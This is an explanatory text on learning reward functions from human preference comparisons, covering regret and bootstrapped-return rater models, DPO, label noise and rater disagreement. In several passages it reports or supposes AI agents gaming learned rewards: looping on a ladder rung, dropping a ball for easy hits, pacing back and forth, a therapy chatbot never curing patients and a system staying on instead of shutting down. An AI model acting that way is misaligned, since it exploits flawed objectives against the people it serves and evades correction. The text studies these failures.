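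The theorem depends on the restrictive assumption that the rater expects the effects of every clip to fade eventually, so that in the long run the robot divides its time between states in the same way wherever the clip ended. Otherwise she would expect different averages after different clips, and the number subtracted would no longer be a constant. The assumption can hold when a robot wanders off, if she expects it to find its way back, but not when it falls into a pit it can never leave or when a patient loses his sight because treatment came too late. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee where harm is permanent, which is where a developer would most want one.

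Read strictly, the second axiom also excludes a rater who ignores the future altogether. Marklund and Van Roy include her by adding an imaginary state with no reward and treating her as believing that every clip leads there. They also allow for careless raters, as long as they choose their preferred clip more than half the time and every pair is repeated often enough.

### Learning rewards and expectations together

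The developer can fit the reward function and the value estimates together, using a neural network that outputs both and is trained to minimise the same cross-entropy loss as before. The developer then discards the value estimates and trains the robot on the reward function, using the world as it really is. This is simpler than fitting the regret model, because the developer does not have to solve the task for every candidate reward function.

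Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid with the goal in the top right corner. They used two artificial raters that shared this goal. One believed the walls were solid, and the other believed the grid wrapped around at the edges, so it also placed a high value on the other corners. From about 15,000 comparisons of short random clips, the method recovered the same reward function from either rater, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

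That is a lot of comparisons for a grid with 25 squares, although the researchers had made the task harder by excluding pairs of clips that ended in the same square. When they multiplied the first rater's value estimates by 2, 4 or 8, learning slowed considerably because the estimates increasingly outweighed the rewards. Using only pairs that ended in the same square made learning faster, especially when the estimates were large, and a developer who can choose the clips could do the same. But both artificial raters followed the bootstrapped return exactly, and the researchers did not test the method on people.

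They also worked out what happens when raters choose by one score and the developer assumes they use another. The next table shows whether unlimited data would then produce a reward function that matches what raters want, assuming the developer knows how the world works.

| Raters choose by | Developer assumes partial return | Developer assumes regret | Developer assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
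| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if raters' beliefs are correct | Only if raters' beliefs are correct | Only if raters' beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Assuming bootstrapped return is safe when raters choose by partial return, because the method can set every value estimate to zero. The reverse mistake, assuming partial return when raters choose by bootstrapped return, can be harmful. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and leads to a state the rater values at 1, while another has a reward of 0.5 and leads to a state she values at −1. The totals are 1 and −0.5, so she picks the first about 82% of the time. If such pairs are common enough in the data, a developer who assumes partial return will wrongly conclude that the first action has the higher reward. This can happen even when the rater's value estimates are correct.

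Assuming that raters judge by regret can also fail. For example, an agent might be in a good state where staying gives a slightly negative reward and leaving gives zero. If it leaves, it enters a bad state where every step gives a reward of -1. Raters who compare single steps by reward alone prefer leaving to staying. A developer who thinks they are judging by regret will train the agent to leave.

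No method in the table works for raters who choose by regret and have mistaken beliefs. Such raters judge a move by where they think it should lead, regardless of where it actually led. Bootstrapped return therefore helps only if raters pay attention to how a clip ends. People seem to do so at least partly, since Knox and colleagues found that changes in state value carry information about preferences that partial return misses. But a change in value also depends on where the clip starts, which bootstrapped return leaves out. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a separate estimate for the starting state, which would cover raters who fall between the two models.

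### Rewarding means as if they were ends

Developers commonly assume partial return. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that this assumption can do severe damage if raters are really looking ahead. They distinguish final goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream because she prefers the taste, her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she chooses them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

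*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of someone who cares only about winning at chess, and so has a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Keeping the queen has no reward of its own but helps to win, so a rater who looks ahead will tend to prefer clips in which the player keeps it. A developer who assumes partial return will mistake this preference for a reward for keeping the queen.

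This confusion is total in the simplest case, where raters choose by bootstrapped return and compare single moves from the same state. The reward of the starting state cancels, so their choices depend only on their estimates of what comes next. Marklund and colleagues prove that a developer who fits partial return to unlimited data of this kind recovers those estimates, plus a constant, and mistakes them for the reward function. With longer clips, the developer recovers a mixture of reward and value. Both errors occur even if the raters are right about everything.

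Raters who reward progress towards a goal may help an agent learn. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only what they saw in each clip, but in the racing game Enduro the contractors still tended to reward progress towards passing other cars. The resulting agent did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score, because overtaking is hard to learn by trial and error.

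Marklund and colleagues give an example in which even slight confusion is disastrous. Their agent moves between three states, which might be waiting for a call for grant applications, writing an application and receiving the grant. Suppose waiting earns 0, writing earns −1 and receiving the grant earns 100. After receiving it, the agent goes back to waiting, and at each step there is a 1 in 48 chance of a new call. An agent that applies at every opportunity completes the cycle in 50 steps on average and earns 99, or about 2 per step. The agent can also keep writing forever, which earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

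Now suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives writing a reward of 5. Submitting applications then earns (5 + 100) / 50 = 2.1 per step, while writing without ever submitting earns 5. An agent trained on this reward function will never submit anything.

The researchers measure the degree of confusion by a number β between 0 and 1. Ignoring scale and constants,

learned reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

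They prove that any fixed β above zero leads to the worst possible behaviour if the final reward is large enough and the chance of leaving the waiting state is small enough. For β = 0.1, a final reward above 900 and a chance of leaving below 1 in 30 are enough. Such a small amount of confusion can matter because an application that is about to win a grant is worth nearly as much as the grant, and the agent can collect a tenth of that value at every step.

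The danger in the example arises because the agent can reach the final goal only rarely but can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely. The researchers suggest that a chatbot for treating obsessive-compulsive disorder could have the same problem. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for perhaps a minute at first, and then for longer. A chatbot that had learned to value short periods of resistance for their own sake might never ask for more, because a cured patient would leave and the reward would stop. Similarly, a system that earns reward for each step towards shutting down may earn the most by staying on and repeating those steps. Both cases are hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state example. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) develops a broader argument about highly capable agents that pursue imperfect objectives.

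The evidence from trained agents is less clear. Marklund and colleagues cite the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), an agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely instead of going on to the key. But this was probably not caused by anybody's expectations, because the reward model seems to have been trained on labels from a program that compared game scores and did not look ahead. Ibarz and colleagues attribute such loopholes partly to learned rewards that come at slightly the wrong moment.

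The human raters in the same experiment provide better evidence. They too were told to judge only the visible outcome, but they preferred clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Agents trained on their choices fell into repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart was sometimes worthwhile for the agent. Human labels led to clearly worse results than the program's labels in three of the nine games, and better results in one.

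Persistent exploitation occurred only when the researchers stopped collecting new labels. While people kept comparing the agent's latest behaviour, they could mark down a loophole soon after it appeared. This works for an agent stuck on a ladder, because anyone can see that it is making no progress.

### Mistakes about what is already on the page

Another way to deal with mistaken beliefs is to find out what they are and correct for them. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used a simulated user's actions to infer the user's mistaken beliefs about how the world works. By accounting for these beliefs, they recovered an accurate reward function where the standard method failed. Bootstrapped return doesn't require identifying the beliefs, but only because clips show outcomes as well as actions, and raters can tell to some extent whether an outcome is what they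 wanted.

Suppose a rater prefers the answer that recommends rest because she wrongly expects the man's headache to clear up. Bootstrapped return is designed for this kind of mistake. If she also compares longer clips, including some in which patients have rested and are still in pain, her choices can show that she wants relief and not rest for its own sake. A system that knows more medicine than she does could then pursue relief by better means. The clips must run long enough to show the consequences, but a comparison of two chatbot answers usually doesn't show what happens afterward.

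Longer clips do not help a rater who mistakes a false proof for a true one, because she already has the whole proof and is not predicting anything. Marklund and Van Roy assume that a rater's reward depends on states she observes. They leave aside raters who see only part of what happened, and they make no allowance for a rater who sees everything and misjudges it. Their model therefore attributes her mistake to the reward function instead of the value estimates. If she prefers a convincing false proof to an honest admission of failure, the developer will infer that she wants convincing proofs, whether or not they are true. Comparing clips with the same ending would not expose her mistake, which is not about what happens next.

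## Comparing two answers to the same question

Raters who train a chatbot usually compare two answers to the same prompt. The value of the best possible answer is the same for both, so it cancels when their regrets are compared. This makes the regret model much less demanding than it was for clips of a walker or a robot.

### Why the best answer cancels

Suppose that answer A, which sends the man with the headache to his doctor within the week, is worth 6, and answer B, which suggests rest and a painkiller, is worth 4. These figures are action values: the reward for giving the answer plus any reward still to come. Write Q*(A) for the action value of A, and V* for the value of the best answer that anyone could give to this prompt. Then

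regret of A = V* − Q*(A)

regret of B = V* − Q*(B)

The regret model uses only the difference between the two:

regret of B − regret of A = [V* − Q*(B)] − [V* − Q*(A)] = Q*(A) − Q*(B)

If the best answer, C, is worth 10, A has a regret of 4 and B has a regret of 6. If C is worth 100, the regrets are 94 and 96. The difference is 2 in both cases, so the formula gives the rater an 88% chance of picking A whatever C is worth.

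The model therefore predicts the same choice even if the rater doesn't know the best answer or is quite wrong about how good it is. Marklund and Van Roy's objection that people often cannot recognise the best course of action is much weaker here than for clips that start in different places. The rater still has to see that A is better than B, and roughly by how much.

This follows from the formula, not from an experiment. A real rater who learned that the best answer was worth 100 might decide that A and B were both so bad that she no longer cared which she picked.

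The cancellation also prevents the developer from learning how far A falls short of C, however many times raters compare A and B. Their choices are the same whether C is worth 10 or 100, so a chatbot could win every comparison and still give the man poor advice.

If the exchange ends after one answer, an answer's action value is its reward, so the reward and regret accounts agree.

### Where the best answer matters again

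In a longer conversation, the value of the prompt still cancels, but the value of what follows each reply does not. Suppose the chatbot could also give reply D, which asks the man whether his sight has changed and whether his scalp is tender. D contains no advice, so it is worth nothing in itself. If the chatbot would use his answers to give advice worth 9, D is better than A by 3, and a rater who knows this will pick D 95% of the time. If she expects the later advice to be worth only 3, she will pick A 95% of the time. She therefore needs some idea of the best advice that could follow, even though the cancellation seemed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

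The best possible answer also matters when the questions differ. Suppose one answer is worth 6 where the best possible is 10, and an answer to a different question is worth 4 where the best possible is 5. A rater who judges by reward will prefer the first answer, while one who judges by regret will prefer the second, because it falls short of the best possible answer by 1 instead of 4.

Raters rarely compare answers to different questions, but developers may be tempted to do so using a reward model's scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same choices between answers to one prompt, and they lead to the same trained model. A developer could add 50 to the score of every answer to a tax question, and the scores would fit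 the raters' choices just as well. A higher average score on medical questions than on tax questions is therefore no evidence that the chatbot handles medicine better.

A thumbs-up or a mark out of ten rates a single answer, so the rater's standard doesn't cancel out as it does when she compares two. If she judges answer A against her idea of what a good chatbot would have said, her mark depends on how much she knows. She might give A a thumbs-up because she has never thought of a better answer, C, while a doctor would give A a thumbs-down.

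Finally, the rater's error does not cancel if she has the wrong answer in mind and marks both A and B by how closely they match it. An error about C's value would cancel, because it changes both regrets by the same amount. But if she is sure that the man has a tension headache, she will rate B too high and A too low. If she values B at 7 and A at 4, for example, she will pick B 95% of the time.

### What standard fine-tuning learns

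*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* argues that a chatbot's reward model probably learns the optimal advantage, which is the value of an answer minus the value of the best one. Developers usually say that the model learns a reward function.

In standard fine-tuning, raters compare single replies, and the developer trains the chatbot to give the highest-scoring reply at each turn, ignoring the turns that follow. If the scores are rewards, this amounts to a discount factor of zero. That is a strange way to treat a conversation, and the paper calls it "an unexplained decision". Reply D brings no reward until later, so a chatbot that maximised immediate reward would never give it.

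Suppose instead that raters judge replies by regret, which already takes into account where each reply leads. The fitted scores then approximate the optimal advantage. The reply with the highest advantage is by definition the best one, whatever the discount factor, so the developer can pick the highest score at each turn without assuming that the future doesn't matter. She runs the same code and gets the same chatbot, but the explanation of why it works is different.

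The explanation matters more if raters compare stretches of conversation that contain several replies. A developer who assumes partial return and a discount factor of zero would have to ignore every reply after the first, as Knox (2023) points out in *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, while the regret model would count them all.

Knox hypothesizes that chatbot raters judge by regret, but the delivery game is weak evidence for this because its destination is visible.

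### Using advantage as if it were reward

A developer who believes the scores are rewards may want to add them up over a whole conversation so that the chatbot learns to plan. A theorem in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* helps determine whether this is safe. If the highest reward available in every state is zero, a policy is optimal exactly when it always takes an action with the highest immediate reward.

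No action earns more than zero, and every state has an action that earns zero, so the best possible total from any state is zero. Since this total is the same wherever the agent goes, only the immediate reward can distinguish one action from another. The true optimal advantage meets the condition because the best action in any state has an advantage of zero, so an agent that uses it as a reward function will have the same optimal policies as one that uses the real reward function.

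It may also learn them faster, because the immediate reward contains all the information it needs about an action. In tests on 100 small simulated tasks, a standard learning algorithm improved more quickly with a learned advantage function than with the true reward function. This may partly explain why methods that assume partial return work so well even though that assumption describes people poorly.

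However, the learned maximum may not be zero, because comparisons of equally long clips cannot reveal a constant added to every step. For the man walking to the station, a step towards it has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2, but a developer could easily learn scores of 1.5 and −0.5, which are both 1.5 too high. A step away followed by a step back then earns 1, so an agent that treats the scores as rewards will pace back and forth forever. If the scores were 1.5 too low, every loop would lose reward, and the agent would end any task as soon as it could, including tasks it should continue.

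To check this, the researchers compared agents that added up the learned scores with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state, using 90 small grids. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the best loop earned or lost reward and whether the agent ought to finish the task. Including clips that run past the end of a task moved the learned maximum closer to zero, but not all the way.

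An agent that takes the highest-scoring action avoids this problem. The man still walks to the station, because 1.5 is more than −0.5. Standard fine-tuning uses the scores in much the same way, so its apparent short-sightedness helps it avoid the problem too. The problem would return if a developer added up the scores over a conversation. It would be worse than in the grids, where one constant applied to every state, because comparisons between answers to the same prompt allow the maximum score to vary from prompt to prompt. The chatbot might learn to prolong conversations or cut them short for reasons unrelated to what raters wanted.

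### Training without a reward model

Some methods avoid the question of what the reward model has learned by not having one. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the usual goal of RLHF: earn a high reward without drifting too far from the starting model. A number β sets how heavily drifting counts against the model. If π₀(A) is the probability that the starting model gives answer A, the best possible trained model gives it with probability

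π(A) = π₀(A) × e^(r(A)/β) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because it depends on every answer that the model might give. But the formula can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the model:

r(A) = β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

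P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(B) / π₀(B)))

The developer can now train the chatbot directly on the raters' choices, with the same cross-entropy loss she would have used for a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found that it did at least as well as the standard method based on reinforcement learning.

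The term that cancels, β log Z, is another form of the prompt's value. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give A, B or C, β is 1, and the three answers are worth 6, 4 and 10. Then β log Z is 8.9. If C is worth 100 instead, β log Z is 98.9. In both cases the trained model should give A about 7.4 times as often as B, and comparing A with B determines only that ratio. Ideally the model would nearly always give C, but it can learn that only from comparisons that include C or a similar answer.

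DPO treats each answer as a single step. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, extended the idea to longer segments by starting from regret. They used a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards a policy for keeping some variety in its actions, with a number α setting how much variety counts. In that setting, the optimal advantage of an action has a simple form:

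optimal advantage = α × log(probability that the optimal policy takes the action)

The regret model compares the summed advantages of two segments. Replacing each advantage with a log-probability gives a formula that contains only the policy:

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = logistic(α × sum of log-probabilities in 1 − α × sum of log-probabilities in 2)

Training makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones. Hejna and colleagues prove that if raters follow the regret model, with random errors, training on unlimited comparisons produces the optimal policy. They also show that DPO is a special case of this method, in which both segments are one step long and start from the same state. A developer who uses DPO can therefore interpret raters' choices as reflecting either reward or regret.

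The method also prevents the kind of error that kept the man pacing. A policy's probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and adding a constant to every score would break that rule. Whatever the method learns is the optimal advantage for some reward function. With limited data, though, that function may not be the raters' own, and many policies can fit the choices equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has compared. The researchers therefore added a term that favours actions found in the data.

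Contrastive preference learning beat the earlier methods on five of six simulated robot tasks when the robot received exact positions instead of camera images. With images, it trained 1.6 times as fast as the main alternative and used less than a quarter as many parameters. But the comparisons came from an artificial rater that used a fully trained agent and so could estimate the best move well. With 100 or 500 human comparisons, the method was clearly the best of three on one of four datasets and clearly the worst on another. The researchers suspect that the one person who labelled the dataset where it did worst was following fixed rules instead of judging by regret.

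### Tests on longer conversations

Standard fine-tuning doesn't seem to have taught chatbots to ask a question whenever one is useful, as it would have if raters judged each reply by its regret. In *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, asked for clarification only 15% of the time when given ambiguous questions.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that chatbots rarely ask clarifying questions because raters see only the next reply. A complete answer that guesses what the user meant looks better than a question, and raters can't easily tell what the question would lead to. The researchers simulated users who had typed the same words but wanted different things. They let each user reply to the chatbot's question and preferred the questions that led to the answers those users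 wanted.

The baseline was training with a reward model learned from comparisons of single replies. Looking one exchange ahead raised the score for correct answers from 28.3 to 32.8 with Llama 2, from 30.9 to 36.5 with Llama 3 and from 29.5 to 33.9 with Gemma. With Llama 3, the baseline did slightly worse than no preference training. However, the forward-looking labels also relied on the correct answers, which the reward model did not use, so looking ahead may not account for the whole improvement.

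In a programming example from Wu and colleagues, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. One reply supplied a full program that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. Another asked what the user needed. An AI judge of helpfulness preferred the program, but the question scored much higher when the researchers simulated the next two or three exchanges and evaluated the results.

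They then trained a model on such forward-looking scores and had 201 people write documents with it or with one of two versions of the original model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the original. No participants used a model trained in the same way on immediate scores, so the gain might have come from the extra training rather than the forward-looking scores. The researchers did compare the two kinds of scores in simulated document editing, and the forward-looking scores gave better results.

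A version of the cancellation argument still helps in long conversations. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (*Regressing the Relative Future*, 2024) start from a partial conversation, generate two different replies, continue each version to the end and score both full conversations. On average, the difference between the scores equals the difference in action value between the two replies, because everything before them is the same. These values assume that the chatbot continues to respond as it currently does, which may be far from the best continuation.

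The benefit was modest. In five-turn conversations with a simulated user, a model trained this way beat the original model 56.6% of the time, averaged over the turns. Training only the last reply gave a win rate of 54.2%, or 51.5% when training used old conversations instead of the model's own. Looking ahead made no difference to the opening reply and helped only in later turns.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, test regret more directly. They treat each step of a model's reasoning as a decision and calculate regret assuming that the model that wrote the answer, rather than an ideal model, will continue it. With a 4-billion-parameter model, their method won 55% of comparisons on a standard chat test after correcting for length, while DPO won 33%. But KTO, a method not based on regret, won 52% on that test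 and was ahead on another chat test and several sets of maths problems. The training data were also synthetic, so the results are weak evidence about whether people judge by regret.

According to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), researchers have also adapted DPO to whole conversations, and in one case this raised a model's accuracy on school maths problems from 77.5% to 83.9%. Comparing whole conversations avoids having to judge each reply, but it leaves the developer unsure which replies made one conversation better than the other. In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to identify these replies. Their assistant had up to ten exchanges with a simulated colleague to work out what a piece of code should do and write it. They used comparisons of whole conversations to learn each reply's advantage, then trained the assistant to prefer replies with a high advantage.

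Scoring individual replies raised the assistant's success rate from 22.4% to 40.4%, compared with 34.4% for DPO on whole conversations. But the model that estimated the replies' advantages could see the finished code that the colleague wanted. When the researchers hid that code from it, success fell to 31.2%, below DPO's result.

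## What a reward model learns from wrong labels

When a rater picks the worse of two answers, the effect on the reward model depends mostly on whether other raters make the same mistake.

### Random mistakes

Suppose careful raters would choose answer A, which sends the man with the headache to his doctor within the week, over answer B, which suggests rest, 90% of the time. Now suppose that raters click the wrong button in 30% of all comparisons. The data will then show a vote for A in 70% of the cases where the rater preferred A and in 30% of the cases where she preferred B:

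0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

A still wins, but the gap between the fitted scores falls from 2.2 to 0.66, so the reward model treats a clear preference as a mild one. In general, if raters flip a share e of their labels at random,

recorded preference − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (true preference − ½)

An error rate e below one half moves the recorded preference closer to an even split but doesn't reverse it. The developer can compensate by collecting more comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated training with 300,000 labels, about a third of them wrong, and the results still followed roughly the same trend as with clean labels. According to the theory behind the trend, noisy labels require more comparisons.

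Language models show the same pattern. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models kept their accuracy until 30% to 40% of the labels were swapped, although their predicted probabilities drifted towards 50%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it doesn't reflect a shrinking gap between the scores. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured both accuracy and the gap after swapping labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap for a small reward model, and swapping 33% halved it for a larger one. With 10% swapped, the small model's accuracy had fallen by less than one percentage point, which a developer could easily overlook.

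The Bradley-Terry formula already allows for more mistakes when two answers are close, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates raters this way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* calculates that if every gap between answers seems half its true size to a rater, she will choose correctly 75% of the time on a comparison she used to get right 90% of the time. All the fitted gaps then halve, so the ranking stays the same.

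Random errors can do more damage on some tasks than on others. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models trained with half their labels randomised were 88% accurate on safety questions but only 62% on reasoning, where guessing would give 50%.

### Mistakes that raters share

Developers often ask several people to judge each pair and take the majority view. If 11 raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 raters, this rises to 98%. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time with 11 raters and about 2% with 101.

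This problem can go unnoticed when raters' average accuracy is above 50%. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on the easier half of the questions and 40% of the time on the harder half, for an average of 60%. A majority vote of 11 raters will be right on 99% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, or 62% overall. With many more raters, the majority will be right on nearly every easy question and wrong on nearly every hard one, so its overall accuracy will fall toward 50%, below the 60% of a single rater.

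The developer cannot avoid this by training the reward model on every label instead of the majority vote. If 60% of raters choose the worse answer, the best-fitting reward model scores that answer 0.4 higher than the better one, and more labels only make this estimate more precise.

Some shared errors are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also reports that average accuracy stayed between 81% and 85% when all the graded labels shifted by the same amount, as they might if every rater were slightly too generous. Accuracy with the original labels was 84%. A shared error does harm when it favours one kind of answer over another, as when laypeople preferred ChatGPT's advice on sleep and professionals preferred the specialists'.

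Crowds are sometimes right about factual questions. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that non-experts could judge the truthfulness of public statements well by expert standards. A developer therefore needs to know which questions raters tend to get wrong, and the labels alone don't show this.

### When the best answers look alike

Raters may reliably reject bad answers but be unable to distinguish a good answer from the best one, which causes a ceiling effect in the reward model's scores. Suppose they nearly always prefer both A and C to an answer that tells the man to ignore his symptoms, but split evenly between A and C. The reward model will learn to give dangerous advice a low score, but it will score C, which sends the man for care today, the same as A.

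In practice, a reward model rarely gives the best answers equal rewards, because raters still have to choose between them. If raters can't tell which of two answers is better and choose the longer one 55% of the time, the longer answer's reward will be 0.2 higher. That hardly matters when the answers differ in quality by 2 or 3, but among the best answers it may be the only difference the reward model has learned.

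Length is one of several features that can break such ties. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) cites studies in which reward models favoured confident answers, longer answers, or style over content. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped, which left the set as a whole with no information. The bias can also favour shorter answers. In one test on maths problems for *Whether or Where?* (2026), the highest-scoring answers were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and were less often correct.

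Reward models can also give very different scores to equally good answers. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to name a 2019 Wimbledon winner. One popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing that year, scored −18.8. They point out that standard tests mostly check whether a good answer scores higher than a bad one, so a reward model can do well on them while ranking equally good answers arbitrarily.

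They propose treating scores that are too close to distinguish as ties. To decide which scores are too close, they run the reward model repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and measure how much each score varies. This could stop length from deciding between A and C. However, A and C only look equal to the raters, and a tie would still give the chatbot no reason to prefer C.

Mistakes about close pairs may do disproportionate harm. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward model lost nearly all its useful signal, but swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left the signal mostly intact. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that once a developer trains a system to seek high scores, errors among the best answers matter far more than errors among the worst.

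### When fluency outweighs correctness

An example with two features shows how a reward model can come to prefer a wrong answer. Suppose raters value correctness at 3 and fluency at 1, but spot clumsy writing much more easily than a medical error. They pick the fluent answer 80% of the time when two answers are equally correct, but pick the correct answer only 60% of the time when two are equally fluent.

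The fitted reward for fluency is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.4, and the fitted reward for correctness is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.4. If raters share a misconception and pick the correct answer only 40% of the time, the reward for correctness becomes −0.4. The table shows the resulting scores, assuming the rewards for the two features add.

| Answer | What raters want | Fitted score, if they pick the correct answer 60% of the time | Fitted score, if they pick it 40% of the time |
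|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fluent | 4 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Correct but clumsy | 3 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Wrong but fluent | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Wrong and clumsy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When raters are right 60% of the time, the reward model scores the fluent wrong answer above the clumsy correct one, even though these raters tend to favor both correctness and fluency when each is considered separately. An answer that is both correct and fluent still scores highest, so the damage depends on whether the chatbot can write one. On a hard question, it may be able to produce only a fluent wrong answer and a clumsy correct one. When raters are right 40% of the time, the fluent wrong answer scores highest.

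A capable reward model might learn to recognise correct answers to easier questions and apply that ability to harder ones, but reproducing the raters' mistakes lowers its loss on the harder questions.

### One score for raters who disagree

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that a single set of scores can explain everyone's choices. If one answer beats a second with odds of 4 to 1, and the second beats a third with the same odds, the first must beat the third with odds of 16 to 1. People's choices may not follow this rule. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when they don't, training finds the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to those in the data, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

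A developer can therefore change the winner by changing how often raters see each pair. Suppose raters make no mistakes and differ only in taste. A third rank three styles of answer as brief, friendly, thorough. Another third rank them friendly, thorough, brief, and the rest rank them thorough, brief, friendly. Two thirds of raters then prefer brief to friendly, two thirds prefer friendly to thorough, and two thirds prefer thorough to brief. If all the pairs appear equally often, the three styles get the same score. If the developer shows brief against friendly ten times as often as the other pairs, brief comes first. If she instead shows friendly against thorough ten times as often, friendly comes first.

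*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's income, mood or instructions. The paper proves that if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the fitted scores rank answers by their average chance of beating another answer. This ranking is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

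The answer with the highest average win rate may lose a direct comparison with another answer. Suppose C beats B in 55% of comparisons. B is inoffensive and beats each of two poor answers 95% of the time, while C alarms some raters so much that it beats each poor answer only 70% of the time. C's average win rate is 65% and B's is 78%, so the reward model ranks B first, even though C wins most comparisons between the two.

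A Borda count also barely reflects how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for students from low-income families. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth −1 to the 80% who don't need it and 10 to the 20% who do. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention it, but 80% of the comparisons will favour leaving it out.

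The researchers prove that the ranking matches the average value when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. They also prove that no method that uses only people's choices can always recover the average.

The Pell Grant example is about whose interests count. Suppose instead that the 20% are doctors who know that the man with the headache needs urgent care, and the other 80% are laypeople who don't. Now the question is which response is correct, and the majority is wrong. The comparison data could look the same in both cases.

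Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a reward model should learn a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, it gives each answer a mean μ and a spread σ, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. A large spread means that the answer's value seems to depend on something hidden.

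The method was tested on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When the reward model was trained on both kinds of label, with nothing to mark which was which, the text could explain 53% of the variation in the scores, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. This drop showed that the method had detected the conflict between the two criteria.

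A developer can then be cautious by scoring each answer near the bottom of its distribution. In a test on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, while the most successful cautious version did so 13% of the time. The cautious version's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

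The method depends on raters disagreeing. If they all believe that a headache only needs rest, the distribution for B will be narrow and B will look like a safe choice.

### Experts and non-experts

Raters often disagree, even about ordinary chatbot answers. MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, contains four judgements of each pair from workers with different levels of expertise. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports agreement of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, another dataset, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both figures combine disagreements about correctness with disagreements about taste. The MultiPref figure also pools experts with other raters, so it does not show whether experts agree more.

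Agreement among raters is still useful. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) trained a reward model on MultiPref to predict larger reward gaps between responses when raters agreed more about which was better. This raised the model's score on a separate test by three percentage points. However, the same method would make a reward model more confident in a mistake that all the raters shared.

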